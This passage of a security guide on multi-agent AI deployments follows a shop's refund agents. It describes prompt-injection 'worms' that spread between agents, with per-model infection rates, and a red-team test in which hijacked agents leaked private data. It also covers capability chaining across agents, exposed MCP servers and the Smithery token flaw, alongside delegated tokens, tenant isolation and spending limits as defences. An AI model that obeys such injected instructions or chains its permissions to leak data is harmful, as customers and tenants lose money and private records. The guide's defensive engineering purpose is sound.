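| Model | Average share of assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in a row | Share reached among 30 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
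| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The attacker's goals ranged from promoting a cola brand to repeatedly running software of their choice. In one large run, a single document caused 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the assistant may read the same document again.

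Infected assistants sent each new document to the attacker's server, which added a fresh copy of the instructions. A deployer can prevent this by having the harness block unfamiliar addresses. The assistants then have to reproduce the attack from memory, and it degrades with each copy. The researchers also tuned the attack to each model, and all the assistants in a run used the same model, whereas real offices often use several. Tuning the attack for GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI has since superseded, took 4,002 development jobs. For Grok 4.6, the researchers gave up after 571 jobs because of the cost.

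Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) are less alarmed in *Mind Viruses*, which studies ideas and instructions that agents spread by persuading one another in conversation. A short warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them even when they were in its own configuration file. Their method failed to produce one that spread through posts on a simulated social network until they combined it with conventional malware. They call the risk "real but currently limited". The warning is easy to add and worth including, but under the untrusted-model test its effect is only a tendency.

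Enforced limits stopped attacks in two tests on working systems. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. One message got all six agents in a test group to reveal private data and forward the message. It circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, stopping only when the agents reached their action limits. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw and succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but the controls that would break the attack cycle were not switched on in any deployment they observed.

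*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives a simple formula for whether an attack will keep spreading:

R = k · p.

Here k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the chance that a reader both obeys it and passes it on. If 40 agents read every message and p is 5%, each infected agent infects two more on average (R = 2), and the attack grows. If the platform limits each message to ten readers, R falls to 0.5. An outbreak that starts with one agent then reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) = 2 agents before it dies out, assuming that every reader behaves alike. In the simulations with 30 assistants, those infected early passed the attack to 1.3 to 2.1 others each.

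p depends on the model and the attacker, so a deployer can only estimate it, but ordinary code can enforce k. For example, the shop's payment agent only needs to send a receipt number, so an injection that reaches it can't spread any further.

### A grant that narrows at each step

Limiting who can message whom doesn't determine what each agent may do. The shop also needs *attenuation*, which means whoever passes on authority can narrow it but never widen it.

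Suppose Sam asks the coordinator at 10:00 to handle Dana's email about the $40 lamp. Three tokens carry his authority down to the payment agent:

| Field | Sam's grant | Coordinator's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sam | Sam | Sam |
| Acting agent | None | Coordinator | Payment agent, for the coordinator |
| Permitted action | Read his 200 customers' records, refund their orders, reply to them | Read Dana's record, refund orders 5120 and 5133, reply to Dana | Refund order 5120 |
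| Limit | $50 per refund | $50 in total | $40, once |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 10:15 | 10:05 |
| Audience | Token service | Token service | Payment service |

The token service is ordinary code, and it issues the coordinator's token in the same way as the task credential described earlier. When the coordinator later requests a token for the payment agent, the service compares the request with the coordinator's own token and refuses anything wider. If A₀, A₁ and A₂ are the sets of calls that the three tokens permit, then

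A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀.

The payment service makes the last check. Before it refunds any money, it verifies that:

1. the token service signed the token, and nobody has revoked it or either of the tokens above it
2. the token names the payment service as its audience and hasn't expired
3. the caller can prove that it is the payment agent
4. the call refunds order 5120 for at most $40, and the token is unused
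5. Sam may still issue refunds.

It then logs the whole chain, from Sam to the coordinator to the payment agent. If the call goes through a gateway that exchanges the token again, the new token has to carry the same limits.

An attacker who completely controls the payment agent can now issue only the refund Sam wanted, $40 for the lamp, and only once. An attacker who controls the coordinator can choose between Dana's two orders and refund up to $50. Neither attacker can refund the friend's order, 7731.

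Comparing each token with its parent doesn't enforce the $50 total, because a hijacked coordinator could request ten tokens for $50 each and every one would pass. The token service or the payment service therefore has to keep a running balance for the coordinator's token. AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues, caps spending this way. It charges each permitted call to the grant before the call runs. If AGATE can't determine the amount, the grant doesn't cover the call.

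### What existing standards supply

The shop can build most of this from existing parts, each of which covers only some of the fields and checks.

| Mechanism | What it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A new token for each step, which can record who is acting for whom | Whether the new token is narrower |
| Workload identity, such as SPIFFE | Proof of which program is calling, with keys that change automatically | What the program may do, and for whom |
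| Sender-bound tokens, using mutual TLS or DPoP | A token that works only with its holder's private key | What a hijacked holder does with it |
| Capability tokens, such as macaroons and Biscuit | Restrictions that any holder can add and no holder can remove | Who is holding the token, unless a restriction covers that |

Sender-bound tokens stop a thief who copies the payment agent's token from a log and tries to use it on another machine. They don't stop prompt injection, because a hijacked payment agent is still the token's rightful holder and its harness will use the key bound to the token as usual.

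Macaroons, which date from 2014, show how a token can be easy to narrow and infeasible to widen. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a signature

s₀ = H(K, identifier),

where H is a keyed function that nobody can feasibly reverse. To add a restriction c₁, such as "only Dana's orders", the holder computes s₁ = H(s₀, c₁) and passes on s₁ without s₀. The next holder can add c₂, "only order 5120", by computing s₂ = H(s₁, c₂). The payment service knows K, so it can recompute the chain from the identifier and the listed restrictions and compare the result with s₂. To remove c₂, the payment agent would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂.

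A holder can narrow a macaroon without contacting the issuer, which is convenient when agents run in different places. But the issuer then has no record of how many narrower copies exist, so only the payment service can keep the running balance.

According to Dantuluri and Sundi, no standard yet combines these parts for agents in a way that gives each step a narrower, short-lived token bound to its holder, with a check outside the model. The deployer has to combine the parts or buy a product that combines them.

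### Testing a broker

Dantuluri and Sundi combined these ideas in an authorization broker of about 160 lines of Python. It issues a narrower token for each handover and checks every tool call. They generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, and assumed that an attacker had taken over a sub-agent. The sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

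This result follows largely from how the comparison was set up. The shared credential was designed to cover every action, and the broker permitted only the delegated task, so 1.5 is the average size of the tasks in the scenarios. In an environment with 81,000 actions, the same tasks would have produced a contrast ten times as large. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on these choices. They put more weight on the fact that a sub-agent's reach under the broker doesn't grow with the environment.

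Their attacks on the broker are more informative. The broker resisted all 11, including attempts to remove a restriction, to exchange a token for one with broader permissions, and to use a token after its parent had been revoked. It also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any sound signature scheme should. As they expected, an attacker could use a stolen token by impersonating the program that held it. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model call.

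The broker has not yet been connected to an agent framework or tested with a live model. In practice, much of the difficulty will probably be translating "deal with Dana's email" into the right set of actions, since a token that is too narrow stops the work and one that is too broad helps an attacker. An agent can also misuse the permissions its task requires. One allowed to reply to Dana can send her a scam link, and one allowed to read her record can misreport it to the coordinator.

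### What Agent2Agent authenticates

The shop's coordinator asks the courier company's agent to trace Dana's parcel. The shop controls its own agents and token service, but not the courier's agent. The two agents might communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in April 2025.

An A2A agent lists its skills, address and login methods in an *agent card*, a file published at a standard web address. The connection uses HTTPS, so the shop can verify that it has reached the courier's domain. The remaining checks are up to the two companies. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that authentication and card signatures are optional in A2A, and that authorization is left to outside identity systems. A signature can show who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but the publisher may still exaggerate what the agent can do.

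When A2A agents do authenticate, they do so one hop at a time, as *A2ABreak* (2026) explains. If the courier's agent passes the request to a subcontractor's agent, the subcontractor can verify that the courier is calling, but not that the shop asked for the parcel's location or that Sam was entitled to know it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with chains of A2A agents, likewise distinguishes authenticating the current request from the authority inherited along the chain. It concludes that stronger designs need delegation that has a verifiable origin and explicitly narrows the authority passed on.

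Managing a group of A2A agents also requires outside tools. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) finds that version 1.0.1 has no built-in way to admit or remove an agent, or to refer a decision to a person. An extension adds identifiers for tracing a task from one agent to the next, but not tamper-evident logs. Even good logs would cover only what happens inside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an attack can arrive through another organisation's agents along a path the recipient can't see or control.

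In the four classes used earlier, authentication and signed cards are available if switched on, while attenuation is disclaimed. The shop can require a login and a signed card from every partner, and store each approved card to detect changes, as a gateway does when it pins tool definitions. It should never send Sam's token outside the shop. It should send the courier's agent only the parcel number and treat the reply as untrusted text.

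### Limits on runaway delegation

A confused or hijacked coordinator can waste a lot of money without breaking any rule about data. Suppose it divides a task among four sub-agents, each of these does the same, and this continues for five levels. With b sub-agents per agent and d levels, the total is

b + b² + … + bᵈ = b(bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1).

If each agent starts four sub-agents (b = 4) and delegation runs five levels deep (d = 5), one email about a $40 lamp produces 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 sub-agents. At ten cents each, they cost $136.40.

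Retries make it worse because they multiply at every level. If each agent tries a failed subtask up to three times, with a new sub-agent each time, b rises from 4 to 12 in the worst case, and the total reaches 271,452 sub-agents, which cost about $27,000.

A limit of two levels reduces these totals to 20 without retries and 156 with them. But a depth limit alone wouldn't prevent the coordinator from starting a thousand sub-agents directly, so the shop also needs limits on the total number of sub-agents, on spending and on retries. The harness can give the coordinator a budget of, for example, ten sub-agents and $2, and deduct from it whatever each sub-agent receives. It has to store these counts outside the messages, because a hijacked model could reset any counts kept in them.

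The same limits should apply to messages between agents that are already running. On Microsoft's platform, the malicious message returned to the first agent after six hops and went around again. Microsoft Research recommends limiting hops and message rates, and quarantining agents that seem to be spreading such messages.

A retry can also refund Dana twice. If the payment service refunds her $40 but its reply gets lost, the payment agent may send the request again. The one-use token prevents a second refund only if the retry uses the same token, so the payment service should also record the task's number and refuse a second refund for that task. AGATE handles repeats more generally. It groups requests by what they affect, so a repeated request can need new approval even if the model has changed some of its details.

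Staff also need a way to stop everything at once. If they revoke the coordinator's token, all the tokens below it should stop working, provided each service checks for revocation on every call.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one

Some harmful results come entirely from permitted calls, as when the runbook put a server's secret key into a public DNS record. Acharya and Gupta (2026) call this *capability chaining* in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*.

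In a group, the calls can be spread over several agents. Suppose the order agent is allowed to search all customer records, because staff sometimes ask who bought a recalled lamp, and a fifth agent is allowed to send replies to Dana. A hijacked coordinator can request the customer list from the order agent and pass it to the reply agent as the text of Dana's reply. Each agent acts within its own permissions, and none has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, but the group does. The deployer therefore has to apply that test to all the agents that can exchange text, taken together.

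Amounts can combine in the same way, since two $45 refunds for Dana's $90 chair would each be under Sam's $50 limit. A check that considers one call at a time can't detect either problem, because the data flow or total that the shop wants to forbid spans several calls. For refunds, the payment service can add up everything it has paid on an order.

Data flows are harder to control. AGATE stores fragments of what agents have read and checks later outgoing calls for them, but a model can evade this check by rewriting the data. Zhang and colleagues want a gate to give the same verdict however an attacker splits a forbidden effect into steps. They call this property *decomposition invariance* and say their experiments don't prove that AGATE has it. Labels like those in FIDES survive rewriting, as long as every agent passes them on with the data and the model can't change them.

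The shop can avoid much of the problem by never issuing access to every customer's record together with a token for sending mail outside the company. When an agent handles a customer's email, the task credential already prevents this combination because it covers only that customer's record. A recall search gets access to every record but no token for outside mail. When the shop needs to notify the people who bought the lamp, ordinary code can send them a fixed letter.

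## Opening agents to the internet and to many customers

The refund agents have so far worked for one shop. The company now sells them as a service to a thousand other shops, and anyone can open a trial account online. Each shop is a tenant, with its own customers, orders and staff.

When an agent is open to the internet and to many customers, attackers can repeat an attack as often as the service lets them, so even a success rate well below 1% gives little protection. They can also practise by opening an account for a fake shop, emailing its refund agent until an injection works, and then sending the finished version to a real shop that uses the same agent. They can run up the company's bill for model calls. And because one system handles every shop's data, a mistake in it may give an attacker another shop's records without any injection.

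### How many servers are open to strangers

Attackers also look for the tool servers behind agents. SANS, a security training organisation, recorded 49 source addresses that each sent a correct MCP handshake to see whether an MCP server would answer.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that the company's scanners had found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 internet addresses by 28 April 2026. The probe completed the handshake and requested each service's lists of tools, resources and prompts, and 11,379 services listed at least one tool. By 6 May the total had passed 21,000, but much of the increase probably comes from more complete scanning, since Censys had started looking only on 24 April.

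A stranger could reach the services Censys counted without logging in and, in most cases, read what they offer. Censys never called any of the tools, so it couldn't confirm that they work. Some services may require a token to call a tool, and others may be demonstrations. Censys inferred from tool names that 687 services could control a machine. One server that seemed to publish a company's production keys was most likely a decoy meant to attract attackers.

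*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers exposed their tools with no authentication. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. All 119 servers using OAuth that the researchers could fully test had at least one flaw in their login process.

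Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes a scan that anonymously called tools on exposed servers. About 42% of the servers returned real data, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind them. One server returned a named person's retirement balance. Such a server uses its own stored credentials for every request, so the system behind it receives an authorised call and logs no failed login.

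*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. Many of these used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so they were not necessarily open. The percentage is also inflated because the scan excluded servers that answered its handshake with an authentication error. In one run, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call tools without a credential. Three days later, 193 of those 464 were gone, so a company's list of its own exposed servers may be out of date within a week.

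None of these figures measures growth. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight counted roughly 1,000 servers without authorization, but Bitsight and Censys used different methods. The refund company can learn more from testing its own servers. It should try to list the tools and then call a harmless one from outside its network without a credential, and both attempts should fail.

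### Where tenants can mix

Suppose the order tool takes two arguments, `get_order(tenant, order)`. The model writes both, so an injection in one shop's email can make it name another shop. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) proposes removing the tenant from the arguments, so that nothing the model writes can select one. The service instead takes the tenant from the verified credential and enforces the boundary between tenants at the lowest layer it can, such as the database. This is a guarantee under the untrusted-model test if the code outside the model is correct.

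The database is only one of the places where tenants' data can mix.

| Component | How tenants mix | Isolation choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation state | A program still holds the last shop's messages | Load state by tenant and conversation, and clear it after each request | Slower requests |
| Long-term memory | A search returns another shop's notes | A separate store for each tenant | The agent can't learn from every shop's cases |
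| Search index | A query matches another shop's document | A separate index, or a tenant filter before ranking | More indexes to run, or a filter that nobody may forget |
| Caches | Two shops share an entry | The tenant in every key | More memory and fewer reused results |
| Tool credentials | One key opens every shop's account | A credential for each tenant and task | More credentials to issue and revoke |
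| Execution sandboxes | Files remain from the last shop's task | A new sandbox for each task | Start-up time |
| Logs | Staff or dashboards show the wrong shop's data | A tenant label on every entry, with secrets removed | Slower investigations across tenants |

A library the deployer didn't write can mix conversation state between clients. Aviatrix, a network security company, lists a flaw in the official MCP library for TypeScript (CVE-2026-25536). In versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, one client could receive another's response if the developer reused one server or transport object for both. Reusing database connections carries a similar risk. If the service sets the tenant on a connection and doesn't reset it before reuse, the next tenant's request may run as the previous tenant.

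*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a tenant who crafts a query that a shared search index matches to another tenant's private document. A tenant filter stops this, but a developer who forgets it in one query exposes every tenant's documents. If each tenant has a separate index, a query that doesn't name an index can fail instead of exposing documents.

The model's server may also have a cache, which saves computation by reusing work on prompts that begin the same way. *Systematization of Knowledge* cites research in which sharing this cache leaked prompts between tenants. A company that hosts its own model can turn off sharing between tenants and accept the extra computation, but one that buys access to a model has to ask the provider about cache sharing.

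### A cached order from the wrong shop

Dana's lamp is order 5120 at shop 17. Shop 42, a bakery, also has an order 5120, because each shop numbers its own orders. To save database queries, the service keeps tool results for an hour under this key:

```
key = hash([tool, arguments])
```

At 10:00, shop 17's agent calls `get_order(5120)` to handle Dana's email. The cache is empty, so the database checks the credential and returns her order and address, and the service stores them. At 10:20, Omar asks the bakery about his order 5120. The bakery's agent makes the same call with its own credential. The service returns Dana's stored result because it is under the same key, and the agent tells Omar that his order is a lamp being shipped to Dana's address.

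Nobody attacked the service, and the database's check was correct but never ran. Leaving out the tenant argument, as *The Stochastic Deputy* advises, makes this mistake easier, because that argument would have given the two calls different keys. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that an agent may also carry the wrong tenant's data into later steps and tool calls.

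The corrected key is:

```
key = hash([tenant, access_scope, tool, arguments])
```

The service takes the first two fields from the verified credential. The access scope prevents a clerk from receiving a result that the service stored for his manager. The service must also keep the fields distinct. If it made a key by joining a shop number to an order number, shop 17's order 5120 and shop 175's order 120 would both become "175120".

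Separate entries cause little duplicate work here, since two shops never need the same order. The service can keep a second, shared cache for public results, such as a courier's price list, and limit it to results from tools the developers have marked as public.

A test with two tenants catches the original mistake:

```
save_order(tenant=A, order=5120, note="canary-A")
save_order(tenant=B, order=5120, note="canary-B")

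assert get_order(as_tenant=A, order=5120).note == "canary-A"
assert get_order(as_tenant=B, order=5120).note == "canary-B"
```

With the old key, the last line fails because tenant B receives "canary-A". The test works only if both calls use the cache, which many test environments turn off. The developers should repeat the test with an order that exists only for tenant A and check that tenant B gets "not found".

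*Securing the Agent* (2026) sets up a larger test for document search. Three tenants have 100 documents each, and 300 queries have one tenant look for another's documents. The test measures how many of these queries return at least one forbidden passage. Adapting it to caches would first require running the rightful owner's queries to fill the cache, because an empty cache cannot leak anything.

### Asana and Smithery

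Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June discovered a bug that could have exposed customers' data to MCP users at other companies. According to Asana's notice to customers, quoted in UpGuard (2025), the possible exposure was limited to projects, teams, tasks and other objects within the MCP user's permissions. Asana said that the bug did not result from a hack and that there was no indication that anyone had seen another company's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* gives Asana's figure of roughly 1,000 affected customers, out of more than 130,000 paying customers.

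Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and notified customers on 16 June. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status messages, shows that the status page described the outage as maintenance until that day. The server returned on 17 June, and customers had to reconnect to it by hand. They could request logs to check for exposure.

The notice, as UpGuard quotes it, attributes the problem to a bug in Asana's code but doesn't name the component that failed. Asana has since replaced the server with a second version, whose tokens work only on that server and not with the rest of Asana's API. This restriction wouldn't stop a server from mixing up two customers who had both logged in correctly.

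Smithery's flaw needed an attacker. Smithery hosts MCP servers that other people write, and in June 2025 researchers at GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, showed how to take control of them:

1. They submitted a server with a setting that told Smithery which folder to build it from. Smithery accepted `..`, which means the folder above, so the build included files from outside their project.
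2. Those files included a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran the hosted servers. The researchers' build instructions sent it to them.
3. Smithery's build system used the token to store software images, but it also controlled the machines. It gave access to 3,243 apps, most of them hosted MCP servers, and let its holder run code on them.
4. On one server, the researchers recorded the network traffic and found a customer's API key in a web request.

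An attacker could have collected keys from thousands of customers in the same way. GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery partly fixed it and replaced the token the next day, then completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### A shared pool or a runtime for each tenant

Fly.io runs each app on its own virtual machines, but this didn't protect Smithery's customers because one token controlled every machine. Deployers who give each tenant a separate runtime (a container or virtual machine that runs only that tenant's agents) therefore also need separate credentials to control each runtime.

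| | Shared pool | Runtime for each tenant | New runtime for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leftover data can expose | Any tenant that used the same program | One tenant | One task |
| Idle capacity | Little | A lot | Little |
| Delay | None | None while it stays on | Start-up time for every task |
| Stopping one tenant | Find and cancel its work | Stop its runtime | Stop its tasks and refuse new ones |

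Suppose a runtime costs $10 a month and the thousand shops never need more than 30 at once. A shared pool of 30 would cost $300 a month, while keeping one runtime on for every shop would cost $10,000. Starting a new runtime for each task would cost close to $300 plus the startup time, and a customer waiting for an email won't notice a few seconds' delay.

The refund agents run only the company's code, so a shared pool is reasonable if each request carries its own tenant's credential. A shop that uploads its own scripts or tool servers should get a separate runtime, as should any task that uses complicated software to open attachments.

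*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested separate containers in a simulated company with three tenants. No prompt extracted another tenant's data. The defence succeeded 92% of the time against 55 attacks on the infrastructure, but misconfigured credentials and monitoring tools remained a risk. At Smithery, the weak point was also a credential outside the containers.

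A company that rents a hosted agent platform leaves most of this to the provider. OpenAI says responsibility for tenant isolation, infrastructure and the security of the service "often shifts" to whoever operates the platform and the harness. A platform that stores credentials must also protect them. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it can read and what authority it has. This division is sensible, but it doesn't specify whether a provider separates memory, caches or logs. A customer should ask about each component in the earlier table and get the answers written into the contract. Asana's statement about its tokens is a good model because customers can test the boundary it describes.

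### The bill for one abusive user

An agent's prompt grows with every step, so long tasks cost far more than short ones. If each step adds s tokens, a task with n model calls sends the model a total of

s · n(n + 1)/2

tokens. Suppose a step adds 5,000 tokens and the provider charges $2 per million, ignoring the model's output and any discount for repeated text. A normal refund takes five calls, which use 75,000 tokens and cost 15 cents. An email that gets the agent to check order after order for 100 calls uses 25.25 million tokens and costs $50.50.

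An abusive user with a free trial sends one such email a minute for eight hours. The 480 emails cost the company $24,240. Limits reduce this as follows:

| Limits in force | Cost of the eight hours |
|---|---|
| None | $24,240 |
| 20 model calls per email | $1,008 |
| Also 30 emails a day per account | $63 |
| Also $5 a day per trial account | $5 |

The service must reserve money before starting a task. If 40 emails arrive together while the account still has its $5, a balance check lets them all through, and at $2.10 each they cost $84. If the service first sets aside $2.10 for each email, it accepts two and refuses the rest. It can return whatever a task doesn't use. As with runaway delegation, the model must not have access to these counts.

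Even with a limit per account, someone who opens 200 accounts could cost the company $1,000 a day. The company therefore needs a total budget for all trials, and could require a payment card before an account gets more than a few free emails.

Spending limits also give attackers a way to cause an outage. A stranger who floods a shop's inbox can use up its daily budget, leaving customers without replies. Limits per sender help, although an attacker can easily create new email addresses. When the budget runs out, the service should queue the remaining emails for the shop's staff. An attacker can still slow the shop down, but can't run up an unlimited bill.

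### Messages in someone else's name

An attacker can exploit a public agent's reputation to make scams more convincing. He might email the refund agent with Dana's address forged as the sender and include a scam link that the agent repeats in its reply. Dana then receives the link from a shop she knows. He might also open an account under a bank's name and have the agent write to a list of victims.

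Some tool servers make this possible without an agent. Censys counted 145 exposed services for email, text messages or notifications. Wiz found a team-management server that offered anonymous callers a tool for sending a message to a whole group. Neither company tried to send anything, so some of these tools may not work.

The mail service should enforce the limits on outgoing email. It can reply only to senders whose addresses it has verified, using fixed messages that never repeat the sender's text or links. A trial account should be able to write only to its owner's verified address. Each paying shop should also send from its own domain, because mail providers that receive spam from a shared domain may block everyone on it. Setting up a domain takes some work for each shop.

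If the agent can fetch web pages, an attacker can use it to send traffic to someone else's site, and the site's owner will trace that traffic to the company. Limits on requests per tenant and per destination keep the volume of this traffic low.

### Shutting off one tenant

If the bakery's account starts sending scams, the company must be able to stop it without interrupting the other shops. Closing the login page isn't enough, because jobs already running have tokens and may continue for hours. OpenAI recommends that a suspension stop new credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and notify the services that accept existing credentials. For the bakery, the company should:

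1. block its outgoing mail and payments at the services that carry them out
2. stop issuing its tokens and revoke the existing ones
3. cancel its queued and running jobs, including those that tool servers have already accepted
4. hold new customer emails for a person to read, and preserve the logs.

Mail and payments come first because the company may be unable to reverse them. Every job also needs a tenant label so that staff know which ones to cancel. Kale (2026) points out in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that without MCP sessions, ownership of a long-running task has to depend on identity instead of a connection.

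The company can rehearse this with a test tenant. Staff start a long job, suspend the tenant halfway through, and then try its old token. The job should stop, the token should fail, and a second test tenant should be unaffected. Suspending one tenant would not be enough for a fault like Asana's, which was in a server that many customers shared. The company should also be able to turn off one component, such as the cache, for everyone while the rest of the service keeps running.

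## Assigning each control an owner and testing it

Someone has to run the drill for suspending a tenant, fix any problems it reveals and repeat it after the next update. The refund company relies on a model provider, a framework author and the operators of several tool servers, and each may assume that another checks whether an order belongs to the customer. To prevent this, the company can turn its threat model into a list of duties and name an owner for each.

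### From a threat to a named duty

One path in the threat model is an email that persuades the model to refund order 7731, which belongs to Dana's friend. The company writes down four things about it:

- the effect to prevent: money leaves for an order that isn't the sender's
- the boundary that refuses it: the payment server compares the order with the customer named in the task credential
- the owner: the head of the payments team
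- the evidence: a nightly test that makes this call and confirms that no money moved

Each control's owner should be someone who can change the code or setting that enforces it. If two teams share a control, each may leave it to the other. When a control belongs to an outside firm, one of the deployer's employees should still be responsible for getting the firm's commitment in writing and testing the control. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of all agents, including pilots, that names an accountable owner for each.

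### How companies and governments divide the work

OpenAI divides duties according to who runs the agent. An enterprise that runs its own agent manages the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the model provider runs the model and processes the data it receives. On a hosted platform, much of this work moves to the provider, but the customer still decides which actions need approval. A payment connector inside the customer's own network stays the customer's responsibility even when a remote agent calls it.

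*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, identifies five groups involved in agent security. Model developers have the continuing work of defending against prompt injection. Deployers are responsible for sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring, input validation and, where appropriate, logs. Users decide how much access to grant, and outside services such as merchants may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. The Forum lists no duties for the fifth group, the makers of tools and harnesses, although they write the code that carries out tool calls.

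*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, sorts agents into four scopes. A scope 1 agent can only read, a scope 2 agent needs a person's approval for each change, a scope 3 agent acts alone once a person has started it, and a scope 4 agent starts itself. The refund agent is in scope 3 when Sam starts it and in scope 2 for refunds that need a manager. When an incoming email starts it, it seems to be in scope 4, even if the payment server limits it to one $40 refund. The scopes help a company decide how strict its controls should be, but they don't assign those controls to AWS or the customer.

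The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its partner agencies, directs its design advice mainly to developers, its advice on building agents to developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. It asks developers and vendors to build in fail-safe defaults, containment and logging, which is more than the Forum asks of them.

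The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that reads home addresses and pays out money. A shop that followed this advice strictly would let the agent sort emails and leave refunds to staff. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a support-ticket system, exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

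The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hasn't yet settled who should do what. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims at voluntary guidelines and industry-led standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), raises the basic question of how a company might identify an agent. In November, NIST released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), with comments open until 18 December.

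NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers more practical advice in the form of ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. They define a "control incident" to cover only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If Dana's white text hijacks the refund agent, the attack itself isn't a control incident. The company's ordinary security-incident process needs to cover the attack, or nobody may report it.

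### Where they agree, and what falls between them

These documents largely agree on what to build: minimal access, records of what the agent did, and limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls such limits the most important architectural principle. It also suggests that specialised agents might one day replace some of these limits, but under the untrusted-model test those agents would provide only a tendency. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) reviews public comments to NIST and lists a deterministic enforcement layer and scoped credentials among the most repeated requests. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that familiar security principles still apply but need adapting.

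Gaps appear where two parties' responsibilities meet. A framework may rely on the tool to check a refund's arguments, while the tool accepts any request with a valid credential. Similarly, a platform may stop an agent without instructing the payment service to reject the agent's token.

Providers have an interest in leaving security work to customers, because the more customers have to configure, the less providers have to fix or pay for. OpenAI and AWS sell agent platforms, and the Forum represents companies that build the models. AWS also recommends controls that its own product, AgentCore, supplies. Advice from all three may still be sound, and government agencies with no product to sell give much of the same advice. But a deployer should check what each provider leaves out of its own list of duties.

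### A duty matrix for the refund agent

In the matrix below, bold type marks the owner of each control. One company can fill several columns, as the refund company does by being the deployer and also operating its own order server.

| Control | Model provider | Framework author | Tool or server operator | Deployer | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limits and approvals | None | Passes on the exact arguments | **Refuses or holds refunds above the limits** | Sets limits and names approvers | A $5,000 request moves no money |
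| Rules for tool calls | None | Runs a check before every call | Validates the arguments again | **Writes the rules** | Every forbidden call in the test script fails |
| Task credentials | None | Keeps them out of the prompt | Rejects expired or misdirected tokens | **Issues one for each task** | Old and misdirected tokens fail |
| Sandbox and network limits | None | Ships them switched on | None | **Chooses folders and destinations** | A planted key stays unread, and a test server receives nothing |
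| Tenant separation | Separates prompt caches | Clears state between requests | Takes the tenant from the credential | **Separates memory, indexes and caches** | Tenant B never receives tenant A's marker |
| Approved tool definitions | None | Accepts stored definitions | Announces changes | **Reviews and pins them** | A changed tool stops working until review |
| Spending and delegation limits | Caps the account's bill | Counts calls outside the model | Limits the rate of calls | **Sets the budgets** | A request for 1,000 sub-agents stops at ten |
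| Resistance to injection | **Trains and tests the model** | Labels outside text | Strips hidden text | Adds filters | A success rate, with the number and type of attacks |
| Logs | Supplies usage records | Records calls and decisions | Records completed effects | **Joins and protects the records** | Staff can trace a refund back to its email |
| Stopping and revocation | Disables the account's key | Cancels running tasks | Rejects revoked tokens and cancels jobs | **Decides, and runs the drill** | The job stops and the old token fails |

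Injection resistance is the only control in the matrix that cannot provide a guarantee. It belongs there because it reduces how often the other controls are needed.

### Should framework authors own the defaults?

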